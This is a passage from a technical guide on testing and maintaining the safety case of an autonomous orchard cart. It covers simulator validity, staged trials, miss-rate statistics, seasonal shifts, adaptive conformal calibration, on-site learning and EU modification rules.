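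*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five vision-language-action policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The next two rows of the table cover *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a large collection of simulated environments, and *RoboWorld* (2026), in which a neural network generates the video the robot would have seen. The RoboWorld figure comes from the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

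| Simulator | Real comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 5 policies at a table | Rank correlation 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | The same 5 policies | Rank correlation 0.58 |
| REALM | The same 5 policies | Rank correlation 0.70 |
| MolmoSpaces | 752 attempts to pick up an object | Rank correlation 0.98, linear 0.96 |
| RoboWorld | 8 policies | Linear correlation 0.989 |

On average, the best simulators therefore predict well which of several policies will do better, but accuracy varies widely with the type of change being tested. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly when the wording of the instructions changed, but its rank correlation was zero when lighting, contrast or blur changed. None of the three simulators in that comparison had a rank correlation above 0.70 for such visual changes, which an outdoor robot encounters every day.

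A simulator can also mislead testers about which weakness is worst. On the real arms, unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced this order, but VLA-Arena made layout changes look by far the worst and unfamiliar objects fairly harmless. An orchard simulator with the same fault might lead the manufacturer to spend a month on tree spacing when the detector was actually failing on rain capes.

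Training the policies on a little simulator data before evaluating them raised REALM's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. This is useful for comparing policies, but the policy tested in the simulator then differs slightly from the one used on the farm. Too much of this training also made the results less informative.

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real results would not give the manufacturer the detector's real miss rate. Suppose three versions of the cart's detector miss 2%, 4% and 6% of pickers in the orchard, and 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6% in the simulator. Both correlations are exactly 1, although the simulator makes every version look ten times as safe as it is. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found a milder form of this problem with ropes and soft toys. For some policies, the simulated success rate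 rose and fell with the real one during training but did not match it. The developers attribute the mismatch to remaining differences in appearance and physics, and to the small number of trials, 16 to 27 for each stage of training.

These comparisons all measured whether robot arms completed tasks, not how often a vehicle struck a person among trees. For the cart, simulation is best suited to choosing which scenes to stage for real and to rejecting bad versions, such as one that drives into simulated pickers, before testing them near people.

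### Staged trials with dummies and people

The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), a British project, has written procedures for three trials of small and medium-sized farm robots. A robot must pass each trial before it may enter the next. The procedures are *HRI: Off-line Detection and Tracking Tests*, *HRI: Live Detection Tests* and *Safety: Stopping and Collision Avoidance Tests* (all 2025).

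| Trial | Robot | People and objects | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | Not needed | Image sequences with every person marked | Left to each project |
| Live detection | Stands still | Dummies, and adults in light, dark and high-visibility clothing, some carrying boxes or partly hidden | None stated; an observer records the detection rate |
| Stopping and avoidance | Drives at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s | Standing and moving dummies, a trolley, cardboard boxes | 95% detection, reaction within 0.5 s, 300 mm clearance, no collisions |

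Real people take part only while the robot is stationary, so a mistake cannot hurt them. The moving robot meets dummies.

A pass would be weak evidence of how safe the orchard cart is on a difficult day. The trials require firm, dry ground and light between 100 and 1,000 lux, much dimmer than direct sun. The dummies are as tall as adults. A moving dummy enters the path five seconds before the robot arrives, which gives a robot travelling at 1 m/s five metres of warning. A picker who steps out from behind a tree gives much less. ARRNet also requires only five repeats of each trial, and a detector that misses one person in five would complete all five without a miss about a third of the time.

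Other protocols cover some of these gaps. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) reviews French and Japanese test methods. The French series includes a chamber that produces fog and rain, and a heated child dummy that stands or lies between orchard rows. The Japanese series includes a check that a tractor will not start moving while somebody is in its danger zone. That check is directly relevant to people cleaning a robot, but it is optional. Piovaccari and colleagues note that such machines still have no internationally recognised certification.

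COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021), from a European project on robot safety, requires testers to look for the worst permitted case. They vary the season, daylight, vegetation, dust, fog and rain, and repeat the test on the ground where braking takes longest. The protocol suggests, for example, testing at 110% of the planned speed and 110% of the rated load. The obstacle, taken from the 2018 edition of ISO 18497, is two stacked cylinders of matte olive-green plastic, 80 cm tall in total and filled with water.

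The cylinder is a fair test for a laser scanner but a poor one for a learned detector, which might detect every picker and miss a green cylinder, or do the reverse. The cart needs to be tested with both the cylinder and realistic dummies, including one crouching, one child-sized, and one on a ladder.

After testing with dummies, the manufacturer still has to find out how the moving cart responds to real people, who hesitate, turn round and bend down. At first, adults who know the plan can work in the next row, behind a fence that doesn't block the cart's sensors. Then a few trained pickers can share a row with the cart while it runs at reduced speed and somebody beside it holds a stop button. Tests of a child running into the cart's path should use a dummy on a trolley instead of a person.

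### How many clean encounters a claim needs

Suppose the detector misses each picker with probability *p*. The chance of *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean trial, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The approximation is too crude for five clean repeats, where the exact bound is 45%. A detector that misses nearly half of all people could therefore pass them. The cart needs about 30,000 clean encounters to support a claim of fewer than one miss in 10,000. A single miss raises that number considerably.

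| Misses in the trial | Encounters needed to claim under 1 in 10,000 | Working days for one cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 75 |
| 1 | 47,500 | 119 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 158 |
| 3 | 77,600 | 194 |

The detector also has to be much better than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. If it misses one picker in 30,000, three times better than required, it has only a 37% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, it could miss no more than about one in 285,000.

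A manufacturer may be tempted to restart the trial after a miss. A detector that misses exactly one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. The manufacturer should therefore fix the length of the trial in advance and report every attempt. If it repairs the detector after a miss, the count restarts from zero, but the safety case should still mention the failed trial.

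Independence is harder to achieve. Thirty thousand encounters with the same ten pickers in two dry months are not 30,000 independent trials. If the detector's weakness is a particular green jacket, the encounters have sampled only ten jackets. If the detector recognises all ten, that shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of pickers wear something it cannot recognise.

The trial also needs a way to discover when the cart fails to detect a person, because the cart's log contains no entry for these misses. Pickers could carry position tags, or a reviewer could watch video from cameras mounted on the trees.

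The cart's limit is stricter than one miss in 10,000. One strike in five million rows is equivalent to one in ten million encounters. If one in a hundred missed pickers is in the cart's path, the detector may miss only one picker in 100,000. Proving this by counting would take 300,000 encounters without a miss, or three years for one cart.

### Reducing the number of trials

Most encounters are easy for the detector, so repeating them in a trial wastes time. Suppose 1% of pickers are crouching behind leaves and nearly all misses involve them. If the detector misses fewer than one in 100 of these pickers, it misses fewer than one in 10,000 overall. Showing this takes only about 300 trials with crouching pickers and no misses. If 5% of pickers are actually crouching there, however, the same 300 trials support only a claim of fewer than one in 2,000 overall. The method also assumes that the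 detector hardly ever misses somebody in the open. Checking this by counting misses would again take about 30,000 encounters, so the assumption needs support from another source, such as a second sensor that reliably detects people in the open.

Software can help find the hard cases. In falsification, a search program varies features of a simulated scene, such as the sun's height, the picker's posture and the density of leaves, looking for cases where the robot breaks a rule. Manganaris and colleagues point out that this is good at finding faults, but finding none doesn't guarantee that none exist. Importance sampling estimates the risk by running dangerous scenes more often than they occur and giving each one less weight in the final estimate. Developers of self-driving cars have used it to estimate safety in simulation. The estimate is biased if the assumed frequency of each scene is wrong,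 and nobody knows precisely how often some scenes occur, such as a picker lying down in the grass.

The manufacturer can also correct a simulator with a small number of real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run *n* trials both in reality and in simulation, and *N* more in simulation only. If Yᵢ is a real result and fᵢ its simulated counterpart, one form of their estimate is

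(average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the *n* pairs) + (average of fᵢ over the *N* extra simulations)

Suppose the cart stops in time in 90% of 60 staged encounters, while the simulator predicts 95% for the same 60. The simulator then overestimates the rate by five percentage points. If it predicts 93% for 2,000 further encounters, the corrected estimate is 88%. The method also gives a confidence interval, which remains valid even if the simulator is poor.

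The team tested this on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, with 60 real trials in each experiment.

| Correlation between paired real and simulated results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | Over 25% |
| 0.59 | Over 20% |
| −0.05 | None |

In the last case, the team had left out the starting position where the robot did worst. The remaining real results differed only slightly, and the simulator could not predict the differences. This is discouraging for safety work, because a cart nearly fit for use also fails rarely. Even in the best case, the confidence interval was 0.16 wide, which is 1,600 times the one-in-10,000 figure in the cart's claim. The method is more useful for frequent events, such as needless stops.

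Near misses also provide frequent data. If the cart stops less than 30 cm from somebody in 30 of 3,000 encounters, the manufacturer knows the rate of such stops to within about a third, which is enough to notice whether a new bumper camera helps. To estimate injuries from that rate, the manufacturer also needs the share of near misses that end in contact, which is hard to measure because contact is rare. The log may also omit near misses with people whom the detector missed completely. Near-miss data can therefore show that the cart is too dangerous sooner than it can show that the cart is safe.

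### Linking claims to evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a particular machine is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a reader can see which result supports what. It should also state what would defeat each claim. Part of the cart's safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
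|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers the cart's real work | HAZOP with pickers and cleaners; accident records | An incident that is not on the list |
| From top speed, the cart stops within 2.25 m on wet grass | Braking tests with 110% of the load on the worst permitted ground | Mud or a slope outside the tested range |
| The detector misses at most 1 picker in 10,000 | 30,000 clean encounters, checked against position tags | Too few different people or kinds of weather |
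| At most 1 missed picker in 100 is in the cart's path | Recordings of where pickers stand | Narrower rows |
| The scanner stops the cart for at least 9 in 10 of the people the detector misses | About 30 clean trials with people hidden from the detector | People outside the scanner's plane |

The manufacturer can now calculate the risk. With two encounters in each row, the claims about the detector and the cart's path give

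2 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 strike in 500,000 rows

This is ten times the limit, so 30,000 clean encounters would not be enough by themselves. The scanner also has to cut the risk tenfold, and then the cart just meets its limit of one strike in five million rows.

Testing the scanner on people the detector missed takes only about 30 trials if the scanner passes all of them. Testing it on people in general would not be enough, because leaves that hide a person from the detector may also hide that person from the scanner. But if the detector missed no one in its own trial, the testers would have to recreate misses from earlier versions of the detector or hide dummies until the detector fails to find them. The result then depends on whether these staged misses resemble real ones.

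The calculation does not hold for people outside the scanner's plane, such as a picker on a ladder or somebody lying in the grass, so the manufacturer should not include them in an average with the people the scanner does detect. The manufacturer can add a sensor that covers those positions and test it the same way, or permit the cart only in rows without ladders where a person has checked the grass.

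Somebody who did not design the cart should review the case and try to refute each claim, because the cart's designers have a deadline and a product to sell. The reviewer should have access to the raw recordings, including those of failed trials, and the authority to refuse permission or restrict it to certain rows, speeds and weather.

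## Keeping the evidence valid when the site, season or software changes

A test result applies to the conditions of the test. If the manufacturer finishes the orchard cart's trials in April, the safety case covers a cart working among thin foliage, with that month's pickers, brakes and software. The farmer will still be running the cart in August, when any of these may have changed.

The robot's surroundings change without anyone planning it. Canopies fill out, grass grows over the drain beside the track, snow or mud covers the ground, and visitors wear a new path from the farm shop to the trees.

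The people around the cart change too. A harvest crew arrives with different jackets and habits, and the school holidays bring children. Pickers who have watched the cart stop for them for a month may no longer look before stepping into the row. The safety case assumed that at most one missed picker in 100 is in the cart's path. If habit raises that to three in 100, the unchanged cart will strike people three times as often, once in 1.7 million rows instead of once in five million.

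The robot itself changes through wear, repairs and new software, and some of these changes look too small to matter. For example, an open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever objects a user lists in words. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) compares a list containing only "person" with a list of every category, using 4,400 forest images with nobody in them. The choice of list affected how often the detectors falsely reported people. A farmer who adds "ladder" to the list may therefore also change how the robot detects people.

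### A detector that gets worse without changing

Suppose an early version of the cart's detector misses 0.1% of pickers in open view and 5% of those partly hidden by leaves. Leaves partly hide 10% of pickers in April and 50% in August.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in open view | 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09% | 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.05% |
| Misses behind leaves | 0.1 × 5% = 0.50% | 0.5 × 5% = 2.50% |
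| Overall miss rate | 0.59% | 2.55% |

The overall miss rate is more than four times as high in August as in April only because the mix of pickers has changed. The detector's parameters and its performance on each kind of picker are the same in both months. At 400 encounters a day, the cart misses about two pickers a day in April and ten in August.

The main reason to test by condition is that the results can be updated when the season changes. A manufacturer that reported only the April average would have to repeat the whole trial in August. If it had reported separate rates for visible and hidden pickers, it could count how many pickers the leaves hide in August and recalculate the average.

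Separate rates also help compare software versions. Suppose a retrained detector misses 0.01% of pickers in open view and 5.5% of those behind leaves. In April it would miss 0.56% overall, slightly fewer than the old version, so the manufacturer might release it. In August it would miss 2.76%, more than the old version.

The recalculation is valid only if "partly hidden" means the same thing in both months. In August the leaves may cover a picker's whole body except one arm. If the miss rate for people behind leaves rises to 10%, the overall rate is 5.05%, and the manufacturer could not have predicted that by reweighting April's figures. The manufacturer therefore still needs a smaller trial in August, concentrated on partly hidden people.

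### What researchers have measured across seasons

In *OrchardBench* (2026), a simulated apple orchard, researchers made the foliage denser and changed nothing else. The share of fruit detections that were real fell from 0.98 to 0.81, and the share of picking attempts that ended with an apple in the bin fell from 0.47 to 0.34. For the cart, a similar rise in false detections would mean more needless stops. Missing objects that are there is more dangerous, and this happened in the forest measurements in *Viking Hill Dataset*, where the share of trunks that the camera found fell by about 8% in high vegetation. The high-vegetation recordings also had harsher contrast from the sun, so vegetation was not the only cause. Seasonal changes tend to occur together, which makes them hard to test one at a time.

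The longest of these studies took place in a boreal forest in Quebec. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2026) provides recordings from a half-tonne robot that drove the same six routes repeatedly over a year, 64 km in all. *One year in a forest* (Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues, 2026) uses those recordings to compare nine ways for a robot to work out its own position. It did not test how well robots detect people, but a cart that miscalculates its position may also be wrong about where the steep slope or the farm track begins.

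The table shows the errors of four of these methods in estimating the length of short stretches of road. The two camera rows give the range of typical errors for images with different amounts of visible detail.

| Method | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel rotation and motion sensors only | Under 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Best lidar method | Under 0.6% | Under 0.6% |
| Camera, hand-designed features | 1.3% to 1.9% | 1.9% to 7.4% |
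| Camera, neural network | 3.8% | 2.2% to 43.7% |

The camera methods track small distinctive points in the image, and points on the nearby ground are the most useful for measuring distance. For the hand-designed method in the table, 74.5% of the points were in the lower half of the image in summer and 0.8% in winter, because fresh snow has almost no texture. Winter images that showed tyre tracks or rough snowbanks gave much smaller errors. The season is therefore a poor guide to the size of the errors, and a robot would do better to count the points it can find.

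Published accuracy also carried over poorly to the forest. The hand-designed method had a reported error of 0.29% on a standard indoor benchmark, but its average error over longer stretches of the forest routes was 8.7%. The two error measures differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a thirtyfold gap. Adding up wheel rotations and motion-sensor readings gave an average error of 3.6%, lower than that of any camera or radar method without later correction.

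Old maps caused further failures. One lidar method worked with maps from every season, but another was off by 44.5% when it used a summer map in winter. Neither camera method could follow a map made on a different day. In a separate trial, the robot lost its position between snowbanks up to 3 m high while repeating a route it had learned 113 days earlier. Boxan and colleagues fixed this by ignoring every lidar reading less than 2.6 m above the ground, so that the robot located itself by the treetops. People standing on the ground are below that height, so a person detector that received the same filtered data would miss them. After any such change, the manufacturer has to check which other functions use the data.

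### Operating conditions that the cart can check

The operating conditions are the weather, terrain, people and tasks for which the manufacturer has shown the cart to be safe. They protect people only if somebody notices when the cart is working outside them, and a farmer in the middle of a harvest may not. Wherever possible, the specification should therefore state conditions that the cart can measure.

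The forest robot drove easily through 40 cm of fresh November snow but spun its wheels in a similar depth of wet April snow, so a limit of "snow up to 40 cm deep" does not reliably define where it can drive. Similarly, the cart's separation distance depends on its deceleration, which the term "wet grass" does not specify.

| Intended condition | What the cart checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
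| Grass may be wet, but not muddy | At least 0.75 m/s² in the test stop at the start of the row | Slow down and leave the row |
| Foliage no denser than in the trials | How far the sensors see into the row, and how often the detector loses a picker it was following | Drive at the speed for the shorter view |
| Slopes within the tested range | Tilt sensor and map | Refuse to enter |
| Approved software and settings | A code computed from all the files matches the tested version | Refuse to start |
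| Trained pickers only | Nothing reliable | The farmer confirms each morning that the gate is shut; otherwise the cart allows for a running child |

The second check is indirect because the cart cannot count people it never detected. But if it keeps losing track of pickers it had already detected, it is probably failing to detect others too. The last row shows that some conditions remain the farmer's job, and the specification should name the person responsible.

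### Error limits that adapt to new conditions

Conformal calibration, which sets an alarm threshold from past cases, loses its guarantee when new cases stop resembling the old. Feldman and colleagues calculated how much their stop-signal alarm could lose. If the alarm may miss a share ε of stops and its threshold comes from *N* recorded stops, the guaranteed limit rises to

ε + (2d − d²) × N/(N + 1)

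Here *d* is the total variation distance between the old stops and the new ones, the largest difference in the probability that any particular kind of stop occurs. If 10% of the recorded stops involved half-hidden objects and 50% do now, *d* is at least 0.4, and with many recorded stops a limit of 5% becomes 69% or more. The alarm may do much better than that, but there is no guarantee that it will. Even with a *d* of 0.05, the limit is almost 15%. Only changes in the stops count, so starting each row from the other end does no harm if the cart gets into the same kinds of trouble.

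Adaptive conformal methods keep adjusting the threshold during operation. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the basic version. Suppose the cart predicts where a picker will be a moment later and draws a circle around that point, which should contain the picker 90% of the time. After each prediction it computes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The target miss rate α is 0.1, and errₜ is 1 if the picker ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise. The next circle has to be large enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ of the recent prediction errors, where αₜ is the working value. With a step size γ of 0.005, which Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and enlarges the circle. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005 and shrinks the circle slightly, so the changes to αₜ cancel out when one prediction in ten misses.

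The method comes with a guarantee that holds however people move. After *T* predictions,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

If α₁ starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T. At ten predictions a second, the share of misses is certain to be within one percentage point of 10% after about half an hour.

This is weaker than an ordinary conformal guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that it holds only on average over the whole stream of data, so the misses may all come at once. If αₜ started at 0.1, the cart could make 23 wrong predictions in a row before αₜ fell below zero and the circle became infinitely large. That takes 2.3 s, during which the cart covers almost 3.5 m at top speed. A larger γ shortens the delay but makes the circle's size fluctuate more.

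Adaptive calibration also requires feedback, soon after each prediction, on whether the prediction was right. The cart can get this feedback when it predicts a picker's next step, but not when its detector misses a picker. It would then record no error, and the formula would relax the threshold. Adaptive calibration therefore cannot control a person detector's miss rate unless someone adds the missed detections to the record.

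Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, deal with this openly for a robot that crosses crowds. Their planner proposes a route, and a separate check accepts it only if it stays clear of the enlarged prediction regions. Otherwise the robot tries prepared manoeuvres and finally brakes. They prove that

share of moments too close to somebody ≤ δ + r + m + n

where δ is the target miss rate, *r* a remainder that shrinks over time, *m* the share of moments when the robot was not tracking a relevant person, and *n* the share when no action passed the check. The proof does not make *m* or *n* small. It shows what the manufacturer still has to measure.

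In simulated crowds of 12, their robot reached its goal in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on how the crowd moved, and collided in at most 10%. They did only ten runs for each pattern of movement. They also tested what happens when the prediction errors change. The basic adaptive method repeatedly produced infinite regions, and a planner using it reached the goal in only 20% of runs and collided in 10%. With an update that also reacts to the running total of past errors, the planner always reached the goal but collided in 20% of runs.

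Other designers shrink the regions so that the robot can keep moving. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that shrinking them removes the formal guarantee, and that coverage can temporarily fall below its 90% target in unfamiliar scenes. Even the 10% error rate that this target allows is far above the cart's limit of one strike in five million rows. The cart can use adaptive predictions to slow down earlier, but its separation distance should still assume that any picker might walk straight at it.

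### How much the old evidence is worth

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate partial weight for evidence gathered before a change. They criticise both keeping all of it, as a manufacturer will be tempted to do, and discarding it, as a strict assessor may want to do. Their example is a self-driving car that has operated through autumn and winter and will next operate in spring and summer.

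The assessor states only a few beliefs: 80% confidence that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confidence that the new season is no worse than the old one. The second belief is based on data showing that difficult scenarios will drop from 14% to 9% of the total. Many sets of detailed assumptions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable one, so the result is conservative.

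After 200 new scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the new failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises this to 89.9%. In this example, the 1,000 old scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 new ones would, and each additional old scenario adds less.

This method does not suit the orchard cart's move from April to August, because the share of hidden pickers rises from 10% to 50% and nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that August is no worse. The manufacturer could still use the method for each condition separately, since a picker in open view is probably no harder to detect in August. The calculation also covers only changes in the surroundings, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

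A cart at a new site should therefore begin with tight limits, which the manufacturer relaxes as local evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage is short enough that the predicted risk stays small. A rough calculation shows how short. If every miss rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then after *n* encounters without a miss, the chance of at least one miss in the next *m* is

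m / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 encounters without a miss, there is a 9% chance of at least one miss in the next 100. If one in 100 missed pickers is in the cart's path, the chance of a strike is about 0.09%, which is 90 times the cart's limit for 100 encounters. In the first weeks, the detector's local record is too short to rely on for anyone's safety, so the cart needs a scanner, a low speed and somebody beside it with a stop button. It should work only in rows with a good view, and a clean record there does not justify sending it into overgrown ones.

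### Safety indicators from daily work

The manufacturer can use near misses to check whether the cart is becoming more dangerous. Suppose that in the trials the cart stopped less than 30 cm from somebody in 1% of encounters, which would average 20 such stops in a week of 2,000 encounters. If the manufacturer investigates whenever there are 30 or more in a week, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 46 weeks. If the true rate has doubled, the manufacturer will detect it in the first week about 95% of the time. The manufacturer should count near misses per encounter rather than per day, or a busy harvest week will look like a fault.

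Human interventions are harder to interpret. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) extrapolated the trend in disengagements, when a person takes over from a self-driving car, using models that predict how quickly software faults disappear. On a farm, fewer presses of the stop button could mean that the cart drives better or that the pickers have stopped paying attention. Inattention is the more likely explanation if close stops increase while presses decline.

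Neither indicator includes people whom the cart never detected. To find these misses, the manufacturer could give the pickers position tags for one day a month. At the miss rates in the worked example, a tagged day would reveal about two misses in April and ten in August, so one day would usually be enough to show the change.

The runtime monitors can also prompt a retest. Cao and colleagues suggest that when their certificate monitor raises an alarm, engineers use the recording as a counterexample for updating the certificate. For imitation-trained policies, Agia developed a way to trace failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them, so the manufacturer can see which recordings to remove before retraining.

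### CogRun, a robot that learns on site

A robot could also adapt by continuing to learn while it works. Cai, Mao and Lebiere (2026), in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments*, built a system called CogRun that does this without a map or a network connection. It has three parts:

- The Learning-Agent improves its policy by reinforcement learning and sends commands 20 times a second.
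- The Rational-Agent does not learn. It computes safe commands 200 times a second, using established planning and control methods.
- The Coordinator lets the Learning-Agent drive while the robot is inside a safety set, and otherwise hands control to the Rational-Agent. For their four-legged robot, the set required at least 1.2 m to the nearest obstacle and a body height within 15 cm of normal.

This resembles the Simplex architecture, but the Learning-Agent also learns from the rescues, which CogRun stores in a separate memory. Each training step draws on both memories and samples more often from experiences that resemble the present situation, belong to a common type or happened recently. The reward function subtracts a point whenever the Rational-Agent intervenes.

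The stored rescues also influence the commands directly. If *a* is the network's proposal and *b* a weighted average of the actions from relevant rescues, the Learning-Agent sends

(1 − η)a + ηb

The weight η is near 0 in the middle of the safety set and grows towards 1 near its edge, so the robot relies more on past rescues as it gets closer to danger.

Cai and colleagues compared CogRun with three earlier systems that also combine learning with a safe backup. Each system made 20 consecutive trips along a stony forest path while learning. A robot counted as stuck when it entered terrain it could reach but not handle safely.

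| System | Lost balance | Collided | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The difference in falls and collisions is too large to be luck, and the robot was learning on real ground. It is still weak evidence of safety, because 20 trips without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%. In a further test, the robot learned for five trips on the stony path, then continued on a leaf-covered forest floor and a narrow cobbled path without restarting its learning. This test comes closest to a change of site, but Cai and colleagues document it with a video and give no failure rates.

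The obstacles they describe are trees, stones and holes, which do not move towards the robot as a person can. The Coordinator also acts only after the robot has left the safety set. A light robot can recover from there, but a cart at top speed that reacted only when a picker was 1.2 m away would have needed to react more than 3 m sooner. The cart's safety set would have to include the full separation distance for its current speed.

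### Learning on site or freezing each version

The forest results are a good argument for learning on site. No manufacturer can record every orchard in every month, and a frozen model does not improve in a place it was not trained for. If the cart keeps stopping for the same harmless branch, the farmer loses time all season while waiting for an update. CogRun shows that a robot can correct some of its own weaknesses within a few trips.

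Freezing and versioning models helps keep evidence valid, because test results apply only to the version tested. At 400 encounters a day, it takes 75 working days to record 30,000 without a miss, but a detector that changes every night gets only 400 encounters per version. After an accident, investigators also need the exact software that was running. If ten carts learn separately, their software soon diverges, and each cart would need its own trial.

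Learning from daily work can also make the cart less safe. Delays happen hundreds of times a day and strikes almost never, so nearly all the experience trains the cart to go faster. Penalizing each intervention helps, but it also rewards a policy that stays just short of triggering the backup.

The case for freezing software is stronger than the case for letting it keep learning wherever a function protects people. The detector, the shield, the monitors and their thresholds should change only through tested releases, with the previous version ready to restore. The task policy may learn on site if the shield stays fixed, because the proof of the shield does not depend on the policy. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* similarly recommends pairing learned functions with safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means.

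Even then, learning carries some risk, because a policy that has learned to pass closer to pickers relies on the shield more often, and each time the detector may have missed somebody. The specification should therefore limit how often the shield may intervene, and the cart should return to the last released policy if interventions exceed that limit.

The manufacturer can still use experience from the field to improve the detector, but more slowly. It collects recordings, retrains the network and runs the new version alongside the old one without letting the new one control anything. If the two disagree in 200 of 30,000 encounters, reviewers can look at those 200. This review will not reveal pickers whom both versions missed, so the new version still needs trials with tags or dummies.

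### What European law requires after a modification

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation described earlier, defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use that its manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and the added risk must be serious enough to require new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a commercial guide, explains that whoever makes such a change legally becomes the manufacturer and must repeat the procedure for CE marking, which declares that a product conforms with EU law. The exception for people who alter a machine for their own non-professional use would not cover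 a farmer who runs the cart as a business.

The definition of a substantial modification leaves out most of the changes that could invalidate the cart's evidence. Growing leaves and new pickers do not modify the machine. Retraining the detector does not count either if the manufacturer planned it from the start. The manufacturer still remains responsible for the cart's conformity and has to inform the assessment body if that body examined the detector. The specification therefore needs its own list of retests that goes well beyond the legal minimum.

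| Change | Evidence it invalidates | Retest before normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves or grass hide more people | Overall miss rate, distance at which the cart finds people | Count the hidden share again and repeat the trials with hidden people; drive slower until then |
| Snow, frost or mud | Stopping distances, slope limits, old maps | Full-load braking tests on the worst ground; one supervised drive of every route |
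| New path, gate or row layout | Map, hazard list, recordings of where people walk | Survey the site, repeat the affected part of the hazard analysis, record again |
| New crew or visitors | Trials with earlier clothing and body sizes, assumed walking speed | Detection trials with the new clothing; a child-sized dummy if children can get in |
| Pickers have grown used to the cart | Share of missed pickers in its path | New recordings of where pickers stand, and a fresh briefing |
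| Worn or replaced brakes or tyres | Stopping distances and every speed limit based on them | Braking tests with full load |
| Moved or replaced sensor | Miss rates, alarm thresholds | Detection trials at every specified distance, then new thresholds |
| Retrained detector, new threshold or new word list | All miss rates, and the scanner's record on people the old version missed | Old recordings sorted by condition, then new staged trials and a new count of clean encounters |
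| Retrained or learning task policy behind an unchanged shield | Success rate, needless stops, frequency of shield interventions | Simulation and staged trials with dummies, then a supervised period with a limit on interventions |
| Substantial modification under EU law, such as a picking arm that the manufacturer did not plan for and that needs new guards linked to the safety controls | The declaration of conformity for the affected machine | Whoever made the change carries out a new risk assessment and conformity assessment, updates the technical file and applies a new CE marking |
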